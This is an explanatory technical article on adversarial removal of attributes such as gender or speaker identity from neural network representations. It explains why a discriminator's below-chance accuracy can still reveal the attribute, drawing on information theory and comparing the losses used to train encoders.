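# Why a discriminator's accuracy can mislead when testing whether a representation has lost information

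## What does it mean for a representation to lose information, and how is a discriminator used to test it?

In machine learning, attribute removal means changing a model so that the numbers it computes internally no longer reveal some property of its input, such as who is speaking in a recording or whether a woman or a man wrote a text. Researchers usually check the result by training a classifier to predict the property from those numbers, and they treat low accuracy as evidence that information about the property is gone. How strong that evidence is depends on what it means for information to be absent and on what a classifier's accuracy measures.

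### A text encoder that should not carry gender

A company might sort customer reviews by sentiment, meaning how pleased or displeased the writer was. One part of its neural network, the *encoder*, turns each review into a vector of a few hundred numbers, the *representation*. A second part predicts the sentiment from that vector alone. The company wants the vector to keep information about sentiment but not about the writer's gender. The property that the representation should lose is called the *attribute*, and it has K possible classes. Here the attribute is gender, and K is 2 because the data sets in this field mostly record gender as binary. In this example, women wrote exactly half of the reviews.

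Li, Baldwin and Cohn (2018), in *Towards Robust and Privacy-preserving Text Representations*, built almost exactly this system with reviews from the site TrustPilot. The vectors already contained personal information after training for sentiment alone. A classifier given these vectors got the writer's gender right 66.9% of the time, compared with 62.3% for always choosing the more common gender. It got the writer's country, out of five, right 53.4% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing at random.

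Deleting telltale words from the text beforehand helps only in part. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, predicted gender from synthetic job applications, using nine off-the-shelf models to turn each applicant's biography into a vector. Men and women were equally common in the data. Accuracy was between 96.9% and 99.5% with the original biographies, and still between 74.5% and 80.2% after names, pronouns and titles were removed. Word choice and style evidently reveal a good deal about gender, which is why many researchers work on the representation itself.

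The best-known way of doing so was developed to help a classifier trained on one domain, such as film reviews, work on another, such as book reviews. Theory suggested that such transfer works best when an input's domain cannot be identified from its representation. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) therefore added a second classifier that learned to identify the domain, and trained the encoder to increase that classifier's error. Edwards and Storkey (2015) applied the idea to fairness and privacy in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*. In one experiment, their network predicted from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, with gender as the attribute to remove. In another, it erased text from photographs of faces.

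All of these uses are current. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) lists recent applications in depression detection and emotion recognition. *Multi-Level Privacy-Preserving Dementia Detection from Speech via Targeted Adversarial Obfuscation* (2026) applies the method to medical recordings, where the goal is to remove the speaker's identity but keep the rhythm and melody of speech, which help with diagnosis. *SISER* (Choi, Kang and Kim, 2026) suppresses speaker identity so that an emotion recogniser trained on eight speakers will also work on new speakers.

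### What the discriminator puts out

These systems train the encoder against a classifier called the *discriminator*, which predicts the attribute from the representation. Each training step adjusts the discriminator to predict gender better, and adjusts the encoder to make those predictions worse while keeping sentiment predictable. To make the gender predictions worse, many systems use a gradient reversal layer, invented by Ganin and colleagues, which flips the sign of the gradient as it passes from the discriminator back to the encoder. Others use a different loss function for the encoder.

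For each review the discriminator first computes one score per class. A function called softmax then converts the scores a₁ to a_K into probabilities:

p_k = exp(a_k) / (exp(a₁) + … + exp(a_K))

The probabilities are all positive and add up to one. For instance, scores of 2 for "woman" and 0 for "man" become probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12.

*Cross-entropy* is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the true class. It is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. The review just described contributes 0.18 bits to the average if a woman wrote it and 3.07 bits if a man did, so confident mistakes raise the cross-entropy sharply. A discriminator that always assigns a probability of 0.5 to each class has a cross-entropy of exactly 1 bit per review.

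Accuracy uses the same probabilities more crudely. It takes the most probable class as the answer (the *argmax reading*) and measures the share of reviews where that answer is correct. *Softmax Regression Implementation*, a chapter of the textbook Dive into Deep Learning, points out that training minimises cross-entropy while people judge the finished classifier by its accuracy. The two measures can differ widely because accuracy ignores how confident the discriminator is. A probability of 0.51 for the true class earns the same credit as one of 0.99, and a probability of 0.49 counts as just as wrong as one of 0.01.

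### Lost information means independence

A representation has lost all information about gender when the two are statistically independent. In the running example, every vector is then as likely to come from a woman's review as from a man's, so even someone with unlimited skill and computing power could not use the vector to guess the reviewer's gender correctly more than half the time.

*Mutual information* turns this into a quantity. Write A for the attribute and R for the representation:

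I(A; R) = H(A) − H(A | R)

The first term, the entropy of A, is the uncertainty about the writer's gender before seeing the vector, which is 1 bit when women and men are equally common. The second is the average uncertainty that remains after seeing it. If the vector completely determines gender in this balanced case, the mutual information is 1 bit. The mutual information is zero exactly when A and R are independent.

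In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) say the goal of removal is a representation that has zero mutual information with the attribute and as much as possible with everything else in the input. The second condition is needed because, as Edwards and Storkey note, an encoder can meet the first by producing the same vector for every input, which would also remove the sentiment.

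Nobody can simply read the mutual information off a trained network. The formula needs the true probability of each gender given each possible vector, and those probabilities are unknown. A classifier supplies an estimate of them. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show what the estimate is good for:

I(A; R) ≥ H(A) − cross-entropy of the classifier

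The two sides differ by the average divergence between the classifier's probabilities and the true ones. Since a divergence is never negative, a poor classifier can only make the right-hand side too small. Sampling error can still make it too large, but that error shrinks as the test set grows.

The inequality can therefore show that the vectors hold information about gender, but not that they hold none. If a discriminator reaches a cross-entropy of 0.8 bits on reviews it wasn't trained on, the vectors hold at least 0.2 bits about gender. If it reaches only 1 bit, the inequality guarantees at least 0 bits, which is always true, and the real figure could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

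A discriminator computes its answer only from the vector, and processing cannot create information. If it correctly predicts the writers' genders on new reviews more often than chance allows, the vector must contain something about gender. But low accuracy does not show that the information is missing. For example, a representation could consist of two numbers, where the first is random noise and the second is +1 for every woman and −1 for every man. A discriminator that gives all its weight to the first number will be right half the time, even though one that used the second could identify gender perfectly. *Probing Graph Representations* (2023) gives the general rule that good performance is evidence that the information is there, while low performance leaves open whether it is missing or that classifier just can't use it.

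Edwards and Storkey overstate what their method achieves when they write that minimising the adversary's performance "ensures there is little or no information" about the attribute in the representation. That would follow if the adversary were always the best possible classifier, but in the same paper they call it unrealistic to expect training to find that optimum. In the theory behind the method, the divergence that Ganin and colleagues try to reduce is defined by the most successful classifier in a whole family, and the discriminator is only a substitute for that classifier.

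### The discriminator and the fresh probe

Researchers can test for lost information with either of two classifiers. One is the discriminator itself, which is already available when training ends. Li and colleagues applied their discriminators to test data as attackers and took lower performance to mean better privacy for the writers. By that measure the training worked, since accuracy fell from 66.9% to 62.9% on gender and from 53.4% to 22.1% on country, leaving both within a few points of guessing.

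The other is a *fresh probe*. The researcher fixes the encoder, runs the texts through it, and trains a new classifier from scratch on the resulting vectors. The technique comes from a broader line of work on what neural networks encode. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of that work, gives the example of a second classifier that predicts parts of speech from a sentiment model's internal vectors. In attribute removal, the encoder has been trained specifically to make one discriminator fail, but it has had no chance to adapt to the probe, which is trained only after the encoder is fixed.

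Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, call an attribute "leaked" if someone can train a classifier to predict it from the representation with better than chance accuracy, and "guarded" if no one can. *Chance level* is the accuracy expected from predictions that are independent of the attribute, which is 1/K for K balanced classes and so 50% in their data. In one experiment, they tried to remove the author's race from representations of tweets, and the discriminator ended at 49.0%. A new probe with the same architecture, trained and tested on the same data, reached 56.0%. The attribute had therefore leaked under their definitions, although the discriminator's score alone would have suggested that it was guarded. It is also much harder to establish that an attribute is guarded than that it has leaked, because the definition covers every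 classifier anyone could train and an experiment tries only a few. Eight years later, Simai and colleagues still say that existing nonlinear methods leave it uncertain whether the attribute is gone or only harder to recover.

### An accuracy of 0%

Suppose the discriminator in the running example gets every review wrong, so its accuracy is 0%. It gives the higher probability to "man" for each woman and to "woman" for each man.

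Li and colleagues' rule that lower accuracy is better would make 0% the most private result possible. *Privacy-preserving Neural Representations of Text* (2018) computes a privacy score as 1 minus the attacker's average accuracy on gender and age. Taken literally, this formula would give an accuracy of 0% the perfect score of 1, although the paper also gives an upper bound for the score. Machine unlearning aims to make a trained model forget part of its training data, and there 0% can be the correct target. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) trained image classifiers from scratch without one class of images, and a model trained this way scored 0% on the missing class, as it should. Models produced by several unlearning methods matched that score, but their internal representations stayed far from those of the retrained models.

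By the definition of lost information, a discriminator that gets every review wrong is evidence that the vectors still carry information about gender. If the vectors were independent of gender, any discriminator would get about half of the balanced reviews right. On 1,000 reviews, it would score close to 500 and practically never 0. Ganin and colleagues measure the distance between two domains as 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is a classifier's error rate on new examples. An error rate of one half gives a distance of 0, and a perfect classifier gives 2. A classifier that is always wrong gives −2, but a distance cannot be negative.

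Researchers do not always say which outcome they want from training. In *Adversarial Information Factorization*, Creswell, Mohamied and colleagues (2017) removed attributes such as smiling from representations of faces. They trained the encoder to make an auxiliary classifier give incorrect answers, but they regarded training as complete once that classifier was "maximally confused". On a balanced attribute with two classes, a confused classifier has an accuracy of 50%, while one that is always wrong has an accuracy of 0%. Choi and colleagues make a related complaint about gradient reversal, which trains the encoder to do badly at speaker classification "without specifying how it should fail". Is 0% accuracy on a balanced two-class attribute the best possible result of removal, or a sign that removal has failed?

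## Why can an accuracy near zero mean that the information is still there?

An accuracy of 0% on a balanced two-class attribute means that removal has failed, because the discriminator's mistakes still separate the two classes. Anyone who knows that the discriminator in the running example is always wrong can swap its two answers and identify every writer's gender. Pittaluga, Koppal and Chakrabarti, who trained encoders to hide what kind of scene a photograph shows, warn in *Learning Privacy Preserving Encodings through Adversarial Training* (2018) that a confidently wrong classifier can recover "by simply reversing its outputs".

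### Swapping the answers

The swap also helps when the discriminator is wrong often but not always. If its accuracy is a, swapping its answers makes the wrong ones right and the right ones wrong, so the accuracy becomes 1 − a. For example, an accuracy of 10% becomes 90%. The swap doesn't require looking at the reviews again, and a second swap restores the original answers, so both sets of answers have the same mutual information with gender.

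The binary entropy function gives the amount:

h(a) = −a log₂ a − (1 − a) log₂(1 − a)

The binary entropy h(a) measures, in bits, the uncertainty about an event that has probability a. It is 0 when a is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of 1 when a is one half. Suppose women and men wrote equal numbers of the reviews, and a discriminator with accuracy a makes mistakes equally often on both. After it answers "woman", the probability that a woman wrote the review is a, so h(a) bits of uncertainty remain out of the original 1 bit. The answer has therefore supplied 1 − h(a) bits, which is 0.53 bits at an accuracy of either 10% or 90%. This amount drops quickly as accuracy approaches 50%, to 0.19 bits at 25% or 75% and 0.03 bits at 40% or 60%.

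If the mistakes fall unevenly on the two classes, the discriminator's answers hold more information than 1 − h(a). For example, a discriminator that answers "man" for every woman and for half of the men has an accuracy of 25%, for which the formula gives 0.19 bits. But when it answers "woman", the writer is always a man, and the answers hold 0.31 bits in all. So 1 − h(a) is the least information that the answers can hold at accuracy a, and the representation holds at least as much as the answers.

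Forensic psychiatrists use the same reasoning to catch people who feign an impairment. Tsuji (2023), in *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering*, describes a theft suspect who pretended to have an intellectual disability. Tsuji repeatedly showed him two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more. He picked the wrong set every time, in more than ten trials. Someone guessing would get ten wrong in a row about 0.1% of the time, so the suspect must have known which set was worth more. The calculation does not depend on his motive, so it also applies to a discriminator that nobody designed to mislead.

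### The area under the ROC curve

Many studies report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC) instead of accuracy. In the running example, a review's score is the probability that the discriminator gives to "woman". The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen review by a woman has a higher score than a randomly chosen review by a man, with a tie counting as half. Scores that are independent of gender give an AUC of 0.5.

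Subtracting every score from 1 reverses the order of every pair, which turns the AUC into 1 − AUC. An AUC of 0.1 is therefore as informative as 0.9. Howard (2026), in a set of tutorials called *Data, Numbers, and Geometry*, explains that an AUC below 0.5 means the order is inverted, and that an AUC of 0 can come from a perfect inverse classifier. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) gives the more usual reading, that an AUC close to 0 "implies poor classification". This is a fair description of the classifier's answers, but its scores still separate the two classes almost perfectly once their order is reversed.

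*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) compares wrong answers that language models endorsed with right answers that they rejected. An AUC above 0.5 means that the probe ranks the endorsed wrong answers higher, so it is tracking the model's judgement of its answer. If the AUC is below 0.5, the probe is tracking whether the answer is correct. A low AUC still needs to be compared with what chance can produce. In *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026), even AUCs of 0.18 and 0.22 fell within the range that arbitrary directions gave.

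Speech researchers commonly use the equal error rate of a speaker verification system, which judges whether two recordings come from the same person. This is the error rate at the threshold where wrong acceptances are as frequent as wrong rejections, and guessing gives 50%. *Introducing the VoicePrivacy Initiative* (2020) reports rates of 47% to 58% for recordings with disguised voices, and says this suggests "full anonymization has been achieved". But if a system is wrong 58% of the time, reversing its decisions would make it wrong only 42% of the time. So unless the excess over 50% is sampling error, some information about the speaker remains. In the same evaluation, the error rate fell to between 26% and 37% when the attackers also had disguised reference recordings to compare against, which confirmed that some information remained.

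### Fano's inequality for K classes

With more than two classes, there is no single way to swap the answers, but an accuracy below chance still guarantees some information about the true class. This follows from Fano's inequality. The notes *Information Theory* derive the inequality by imagining someone who sees the discriminator's answer Â and asks questions until they know the true class A.

The first question is whether Â is right. Learning this takes at most h(a) bits. If Â is wrong, which happens with probability 1 − a, the person must also ask which of the other K − 1 classes is the true one, and that takes at most log₂(K − 1) bits. The uncertainty left after seeing the answer is therefore limited:

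H(A | Â) ≤ h(a) + (1 − a) log₂(K − 1)

When the classes are balanced, the uncertainty before seeing the answer is log₂ K. Subtracting gives the information in the answer:

I(A; Â) ≥ log₂ K − h(a) − (1 − a) log₂(K − 1)

For two classes the last term is zero, and the formula reduces to 1 − h(a). For any K, the right-hand side can also be written in this form:

a log₂(a / (1/K)) + (1 − a) log₂((1 − a) / (1 − 1/K))

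This is the divergence between the discriminator's rates of right and wrong answers and those of a random guesser. A divergence is never negative, and this one is zero only when a equals 1/K. So the guarantee is zero at chance level and positive both above and below it.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026) proves the same bound but summarises it as "high error implies low used information", where used information means what the model's output reveals about the correct answer. This does not follow, because a lower bound cannot show that information is low. With two classes, an error rate of 100% guarantees that the output reveals the full 1 bit of information about the correct answer.

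At an accuracy of exactly 0%, the bound simplifies to log₂(K / (K − 1)). The last column of the table gives the above-chance accuracy that guarantees the same amount of information.

| Classes (K) | Chance level | Guaranteed at 0% accuracy | Needed to identify the class (log₂ K) | Equivalent accuracy above chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 100% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 0.585 bits | 1.585 bits | 77% |
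| 4 | 25% | 0.415 bits | 2 bits | 61% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.152 bits | 3.322 bits | 26% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.0145 bits | 6.644 bits | 2.7% |

With four classes, the predictions of a discriminator that is always wrong contain at least as much information about the class as the minimum implied by 61% accuracy. Few researchers would report 61% accuracy as evidence that the information had been removed. With 100 classes, 0% is hardly different from chance accuracy, which is 1%. A discriminator that guesses at random would misclassify every recording in a test set of 100 about 37% of the time.

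### Taking the least probable class

An accuracy of zero guarantees less information when there are more classes, because each wrong answer rules out only one of them. Suppose the attribute is the speaker's identity, with ten possible speakers, and the discriminator is always wrong. Each answer leaves nine candidates, and picking one of them at random would be right 11.1% of the time instead of 10%.

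But the answer uses only the largest of ten probabilities, and the other nine may reveal far more. Suppose that for every recording the discriminator gives the true speaker a probability of 0.01 and each of the others about 0.11, with tiny random differences determining which is highest. The argmax reading is then always wrong and reveals 0.152 bits, whereas the *argmin reading*, which takes the class with the lowest probability as the answer, is always right and reveals all 3.32 bits. With two classes, both readings reveal the same amount, because the less probable class is always the one the discriminator did not choose.

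*A methodology for assessing the effect of correlations among muscle synergy activations*, a study that identifies movements from patterns of muscle activity, gives a similar reason for not relying on the percentage of correct answers. The patterns can also show that some movements are "utterly unlikely", which a count of correct answers may miss.

Cross-entropy can mislead too. In the ten-speaker example it is 6.64 bits, twice the 3.32 bits of a discriminator that gives every speaker the same probability. The inequality from Pimentel and colleagues subtracts the cross-entropy from log₂ K, so here it gives a lower bound of −3.32 bits, which is uninformative because the amount of information can't be negative. A researcher who saw only this cross-entropy and the worst possible accuracy might well conclude that the encoder had removed the speaker's identity. Some losses used to train encoders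 push discriminators towards scores like these.

Karim and colleagues found a large gap of this kind between a model's answers and its internal vectors, though they were studying language model errors, not attribute removal. They gave the model Qwen2.5-3B a prompt that assigned different words to two variables, followed this with 512 tokens of filler text, and then asked for the first variable's word, which was one of about 50 candidates. The model was right in none of 800 trials. Yet on the trials where it chose a wrong candidate, a linear probe on its final layer identified the correct word 39% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing. For 50 equally common words, Fano's formula guarantees only 0.03 bits of information about the correct word at 0% accuracy, but about 1.25 bits at 39%.

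### Complete information at chance level

The argmin reading recovers everything only if the true class always comes last. Other patterns of error are just as informative, and some of them leave the accuracy exactly at chance. Suppose the attribute is the writer's age in three equally common groups, and the discriminator answers as follows:

| True age group | Discriminator's answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
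| Under 30 | Under 30 | Yes |
| 30 to 60 | Over 60 | No |
| Over 60 | 30 to 60 | No |

The accuracy is one third, the chance level, so Fano's inequality gives a lower bound of 0 bits on the information in the answers. But each answer corresponds to exactly one age group, so the answers contain all 1.585 bits, and anyone with this table can use them to work out every writer's group.

Karim and colleagues divide the gap between Fano's bound and the true information into two parts. The first is the information an answer gives about whether it is right. In this example, "under 30" is always right and the other two answers are always wrong, which adds 0.918 bits. The second is the information a wrong answer gives about the true class. A wrong answer here leaves one possible group instead of two, which adds 0.667 bits. Together, the two parts make up the full 1.585 bits. The bound is exact only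 if both parts are zero, which requires all answers to be equally reliable and all wrong classes to be equally likely after a mistake.

The argmin reading doesn't help with these writers. If the discriminator gives the true group the middle probability whenever it mistakes one older group for the other, the least probable group is never the true one. The argmax reading then scores 33.3% and the argmin reading 0%, although the age group can still be recovered completely. Three classes allow six one-to-one relabellings of the answers, and ten classes allow 3,628,800.

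Even with two classes, accuracy at a single threshold can be at chance while the class can still be determined from the scores. Suppose every woman's score for "woman" lies between 0.4 and 0.6, evenly spread on both sides of 0.5, while half of the men score below 0.4 and the other half above 0.6. The accuracy is 50% and the AUC is 0.5, but checking whether a score lies between 0.4 and 0.6 classifies every writer correctly. *Anonymizing Speech* (2023), a thesis on disguising speakers' voices, describes a measure called linkability that can detect such patterns. It sorts the scores into bins and compares how often same-speaker and different-speaker pairs fall into each, so it does not depend on a single threshold.

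Psychologists have had the same problem with forced-choice tests. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, point out that many people who feign an impairment deliberately answer at random instead of avoiding the right answers. They score at chance, as people with a real impairment do, so the test doesn't detect them.

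### Fitting a decoder to the output

A table of true classes against answers, called a confusion matrix, exposes the pattern in the age example straight away. Its mutual information is easy to compute from the share of items p(a, â) in each cell, the share p(a) in each row and the share p(â) in each column:

I(A; Â) = Σ p(a, â) log₂ [ p(a, â) / (p(a) p(â)) ]

Relabelling the answers only reorders the columns, so the sum doesn't change. Neuroscientists have long used this quantity to measure how much a brain signal reveals about a stimulus. *Population coding strategies in human tactile afferents*, a study of the nerve fibres that carry touch, explains that it uses the measure because it captures how the errors are distributed, which the share of correct answers does not.

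The information calculated from a confusion matrix can be considerably higher than Fano's bound. *A Tight Upper Bound on Mutual Information* (2018) gives an example with five balanced classes. The classifier always recognises the fifth class, but it recognises each of the others only half of the time and otherwise answers "fifth". Its accuracy is 60%, which implies at least 0.55 bits by Fano's inequality, while the confusion matrix gives 0.97 bits. Zheng and Benjamini (2016), in *Estimating Mutual Information from Average Classification Error*, warn that the Fano bound "may be a vast underestimate".

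The confusion matrix records only the most probable class, so in the ten-speaker example it would capture only 0.152 bits of the information. To find out what the discriminator's output reveals, a researcher should train a small second classifier, a decoder, that predicts the true class from the whole vector of K probabilities.

The researcher freezes the encoder and the discriminator and runs both on labelled reviews that neither saw in training, then trains the decoder on half of the resulting vectors and tests it on the other half. Softmax regression on the log-probabilities is a good first choice of decoder. Its K² weights and K offsets are enough to reproduce the argmax reading, the argmin reading or any one-to-one relabelling of the classes. For instance, if each class has a negative weight on its own log-probability, the decoder picks the least probable class. Patterns like the middle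 band of scores need a more flexible decoder, such as bins or a small neural network.

The decoder's cross-entropy can then replace the discriminator's in the inequality from Pimentel and colleagues. In the ten-speaker example, this raises the lower bound on the information from −3.32 bits to almost 3.32 bits, although neither the encoder nor the discriminator has changed.

The data for testing must be separate because choosing how to read the discriminator's answers is a form of training. Suppose the answers are independent of gender, and a researcher measures the accuracy, a, on 1,000 reviews and reports the higher of a and 1 − a. The reported figure cannot fall below 50%, and on average it will be 51.3%. The problem grows with the number of classes. A softmax regression for ten classes has 110 parameters, and one for 100 classes has 10,100, so it could fit a good deal of noise. Zheng and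 Benjamini make the general point that testing a classifier on its own training data "introduces significant bias" into its error rate.

If the decoder beats chance on the test half, the discriminator's output contains information about the attribute, and so does the representation. If it doesn't, the representation may still contain information that the discriminator discarded when it reduced several hundred numbers to K probabilities. Testing for that requires training a new probe on the representation.

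### Measures that ignore relabelling

Theoretical work on attribute removal mostly avoids the problem of reversed answers by choosing measures that relabelling cannot change. Zhao, Chi and colleagues (2020), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, define the *attribute inference advantage* of a classifier for a two-class attribute. If g is the classifier's answer and the classes are 0 and 1, it is an absolute difference between two rates:

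ADV = | Pr(g = 1 | A = 1) − Pr(g = 1 | A = 0) |

A discriminator that correctly classifies 10% of women and 10% of men answers "woman" for 10% of the women and 90% of the men. Its advantage, the absolute difference between these two rates, is 0.8. Swapping its answers exchanges the rates, so the advantage stays the same. For balanced classes, the advantage equals |2a − 1|, where a is the accuracy. Zhao and colleagues prove that the advantage is 0 exactly when the answers contain no information about the attribute. It is 1 exactly when the answers are always right or always wrong.

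The advantage also does not depend on how common each class is. If women wrote 95% of the reviews, a classifier that always answered "woman" would be 95% accurate, but both rates would be 1, so the advantage would be 0.

Measures without the absolute value give different results. Zheng and Benjamini describe a meta-analysis of brain imaging studies that measured the strength of a result as (accuracy − chance) / chance, and they note that no theory justifies this formula. A classifier that is always wrong would get −1 for any number of classes, even though with two classes it should get the same score as a perfect one.

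Privacy depends on the most successful classifier an attacker could use, so Zhao and colleagues take the largest advantage within a family of classifiers. They call a family symmetric if, for every classifier in it, it also contains the one that gives the opposite answers. In a symmetric family, the largest advantage and the smallest sum of the two error rates (women labelled as men, and men labelled as women) always add to 1. Symmetry is needed because a family whose only member is always wrong has an advantage of 1 and error rates that sum to 2, for a total of 3. Adding the opposite classifier reduces the smallest sum of error rates to 0 and the total to 1.

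Ganin and colleagues rely on the same condition. In their theory, the divergence between two domains is twice the largest attribute inference advantage when the attribute is the domain. They compute this divergence from the lowest error rate in a symmetric family. They add that, for more than two classes, the family must contain every classifier obtained by permuting the labels of one of its members, and that most common neural network architectures satisfy this. These architectures do so because reordering the output units of a network's last layer gives another network with the same architecture.

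In a symmetric family, the lowest error rate on two balanced classes cannot exceed one half, because any classifier with a higher error rate has an opposite whose error rate is below one half. The distance 2(1 − 2ε) therefore cannot be negative when ε is the best classifier's error rate. But a single trained discriminator can have an error rate above one half on new examples. If it does, training has not found the best member of the family, and it is better to use 1 − ε in the formula. For a discriminator that is always wrong, this changes the distance from −2 to 2, the largest possible value.

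## How does training against a discriminator produce reversed predictions?

A discriminator's predictions become reversed when the encoder moves the vectors and the discriminator has not yet learned their new positions. The encoder's gradient depends only on the discriminator's current weights. Some encoder losses keep falling after the discriminator's performance drops to chance, so the encoder keeps moving the vectors until the discriminator is confidently wrong. Other losses reach their minimum when the discriminator performs at chance.

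### Four losses for the encoder

All of these systems train the discriminator by minimising its cross-entropy, but they use different losses for the encoder. In the formulas below, p_k is the probability that the discriminator gives to class k for one input, and y is the true class. The encoder minimises the average of its loss L over all inputs.

Gradient reversal maximises the discriminator's cross-entropy, so the encoder's loss is

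L = log p_y

*Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced the layer that flips the gradient's sign. The layer also multiplies the gradient by a number λ, which sets how much weight training gives to removing information relative to the main task. Researchers still use the method. For example, *Domain-Invariant and Language-Model-Assisted Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards* (2026) applies it to recordings of typing so that the representation of a keystroke's sound does not depend on the keyboard.

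This loss has no minimum, because log p_y falls without limit as p_y approaches 0. Feutry, Piantanida and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Anonymized Representations with Adversarial Neural Networks*, warn that confident wrong answers can increase the cross-entropy "arbitrarily". Training was unstable when they first tried such an objective to hide people's identities.

Many systems instead minimise the discriminator's loss on a wrong label w:

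L = −log p_w

With two classes, the wrong-label loss is −log(1 − p_y). It comes from generative adversarial networks, where one network learns to produce images that a discriminator mistakes for real ones. Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation*, explain why people prefer it to gradient reversal. Discriminators often become accurate early in training, and gradient reversal then gives almost no gradient, while the wrong-label loss still gives a strong one.

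A loss can also aim directly at a discriminator that cannot choose. Tzeng, Hoffman and colleagues (2015), in *Simultaneous Deep Transfer Across Domains and Tasks*, proposed the domain confusion loss, which is the cross-entropy between a uniform distribution and the discriminator's output:

L = −(1/K) Σ log p_k

This loss is lowest when p_k = 1/K for every class. In *Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations*, Roy and Boddeti (2019) instead maximise the entropy of the output, which has the same optimum. They point out that the encoder's loss then does not use the true class, so the encoder can also learn from inputs without attribute labels.

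Pittaluga and colleagues designed a loss for attributes with two classes. At each step, it treats the opposite of the discriminator's current prediction as the correct label:

L = −log(1 − max(p₁, p₂))

This loss falls whenever the discriminator becomes less confident, whether its prediction is right or wrong.

### Two classes on a line

Suppose the representation in the running example is a single number r. The encoder places every woman's review at +1 and every man's at −1, and the discriminator gives "woman" the probability 1 / (1 + e^(−2r)), so it gives the true class a probability of 0.88 for every review. Training then updates only the encoder and leaves the discriminator fixed. Throughout training, the women's reviews are at m and the men's are at −m.

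The last four columns of the table show how fast, and in which direction, gradient descent changes m under each loss.

| Women's position m | Accuracy | Cross-entropy | Gradient reversal | Wrong label | Uniform target | Opposite of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 100% | 0.18 bits | −0.24 | −1.76 | −0.76 | −1.76 |
| 0 | 50% | 1 bit | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0 | changes sign |
| −1 | 0% | 3.07 bits | −1.76 | −0.24 | +0.76 | +1.76 |

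Gradient reversal moves the two groups towards each other until they meet at zero, then past each other. At zero the representation has lost all information about gender, which is the goal of removal, but the gradient there is four times as strong as at the start, so the groups keep moving. Getting from zero to the swapped positions, with the women at −1 and the men at +1, takes only about a third as long as reaching zero did. The groups are then as far apart as at the start. The discriminator's accuracy is 0%, but swapping its answers identifies everyone's gender correctly.

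The wrong-label loss moves the vectors along the same route, but fastest at the start and slowest at the end. With a fixed discriminator, both losses keep pushing the groups apart indefinitely after they have come together. Some researchers have changed their losses to avoid this. *Migrate Demographic Group For Fair GNNs* (2023), a paper on neural networks for graphs such as social networks, replaces plain cross-entropy partly to prevent "the leaking of flipped sensitive attributes".

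The uniform target and the loss from Pittaluga and colleagues both push the groups toward zero from either side. The uniform target's gradient fades near zero, but the other loss's gradient still has a size of about 1 there. With a fixed step size, that loss therefore makes the groups cross zero repeatedly, and the steps shrink only if the learning rate does.

Feutry and colleagues use another method to stop the encoder from overshooting. They penalise the absolute difference between the discriminator's actual loss and the loss it would have if the labels were unrelated to its outputs. If the discriminator does worse than guessing, the encoder has to make it better. This prevents the overshoot in the table, but the penalty compares two average losses, and these can be equal while the outputs still reveal the attribute. Suppose the discriminator gives "woman" a probability of 0.5 for every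 woman, 0.1 for half of the men and 0.9 for the other half. The two averages are then equal, so the penalty is zero, but checking whether the probability is 0.5 separates the women from the men.

### Why the true class becomes the least probable

With K classes, the softmax function determines which way each loss pushes the discriminator's scores. If a_k is the score for class k, the derivatives of the cross-entropy are

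∂(−log p_y) / ∂a_k = p_k − 1 for the true class, and p_k for every other class

Gradient reversal moves the scores in the direction that increases the discriminator's loss. It lowers the true class's score at a rate of 1 − p_y and raises every other score at a rate of p_k, where p_k is the probability the discriminator gives class k. For example, if the discriminator gives each of ten speakers a probability of 0.1, its output contains no information about who is speaking, but gradient reversal still lowers the true speaker's score at a rate of 0.9 and raises each of the other nine at a rate of 0.1.

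The score gap between a wrong class k and the true class y grows at a rate of 1 − p_y + p_k, which is always positive. If the encoder can move the scores independently, the true class therefore ends up below every other class, and taking the argmin identifies it. The wrong classes with the highest probabilities rise fastest, so the discriminator becomes confident in one of them. Different recordings of the same speaker may produce different confident wrong answers, but the true speaker always has the lowest probability.

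The encoder can change the scores only by changing the vector, so some combinations of scores may be impossible. Suppose a representation has only one number, and a linear discriminator sorts writers into three age groups, answering "under 30" at one end of the line, "30 to 60" in the middle and "over 60" at the other end. The score for "30 to 60" is then never the lowest of the three, so the argmin reading never picks that group. Gradient reversal moves the youngest writers to the oldest writers' end and vice versa, and the argmin reading identifies both groups correctly. It moves the middle group to one end or the other, where the argmin reading mistakes them for one of the other groups.

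The effect of the wrong-label loss depends on how the researcher chooses the wrong label. If it is always the next speaker on a list, training shifts the discriminator's predictions to that speaker, and anyone with the list can work out the true one. If the researcher draws a wrong label at random for each update, the average target gives the true class a probability of 0 and each of the other K − 1 classes a probability of 1/(K − 1). The ten-speaker output described earlier, with 0.01 for the true speaker and 0.11 for each of the others, is close to this target.

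For the uniform target, the derivative with respect to each score is p_k − 1/K, so the derivatives are all zero only when the probabilities are equal. Roy and Boddeti argue for such a target using an example with three classes, where the first is the true class. The outputs (0.33, 0.17, 0.5) and (0.33, 0.33, 0.33) give the true class the same probability, so gradient reversal treats them as equally good, even though the first output favours the third class over the second. Roy and Boddeti conclude that by minimising the true class's probability, the encoder can make the discriminator more certain about the other classes, which may still be informative to an attacker.

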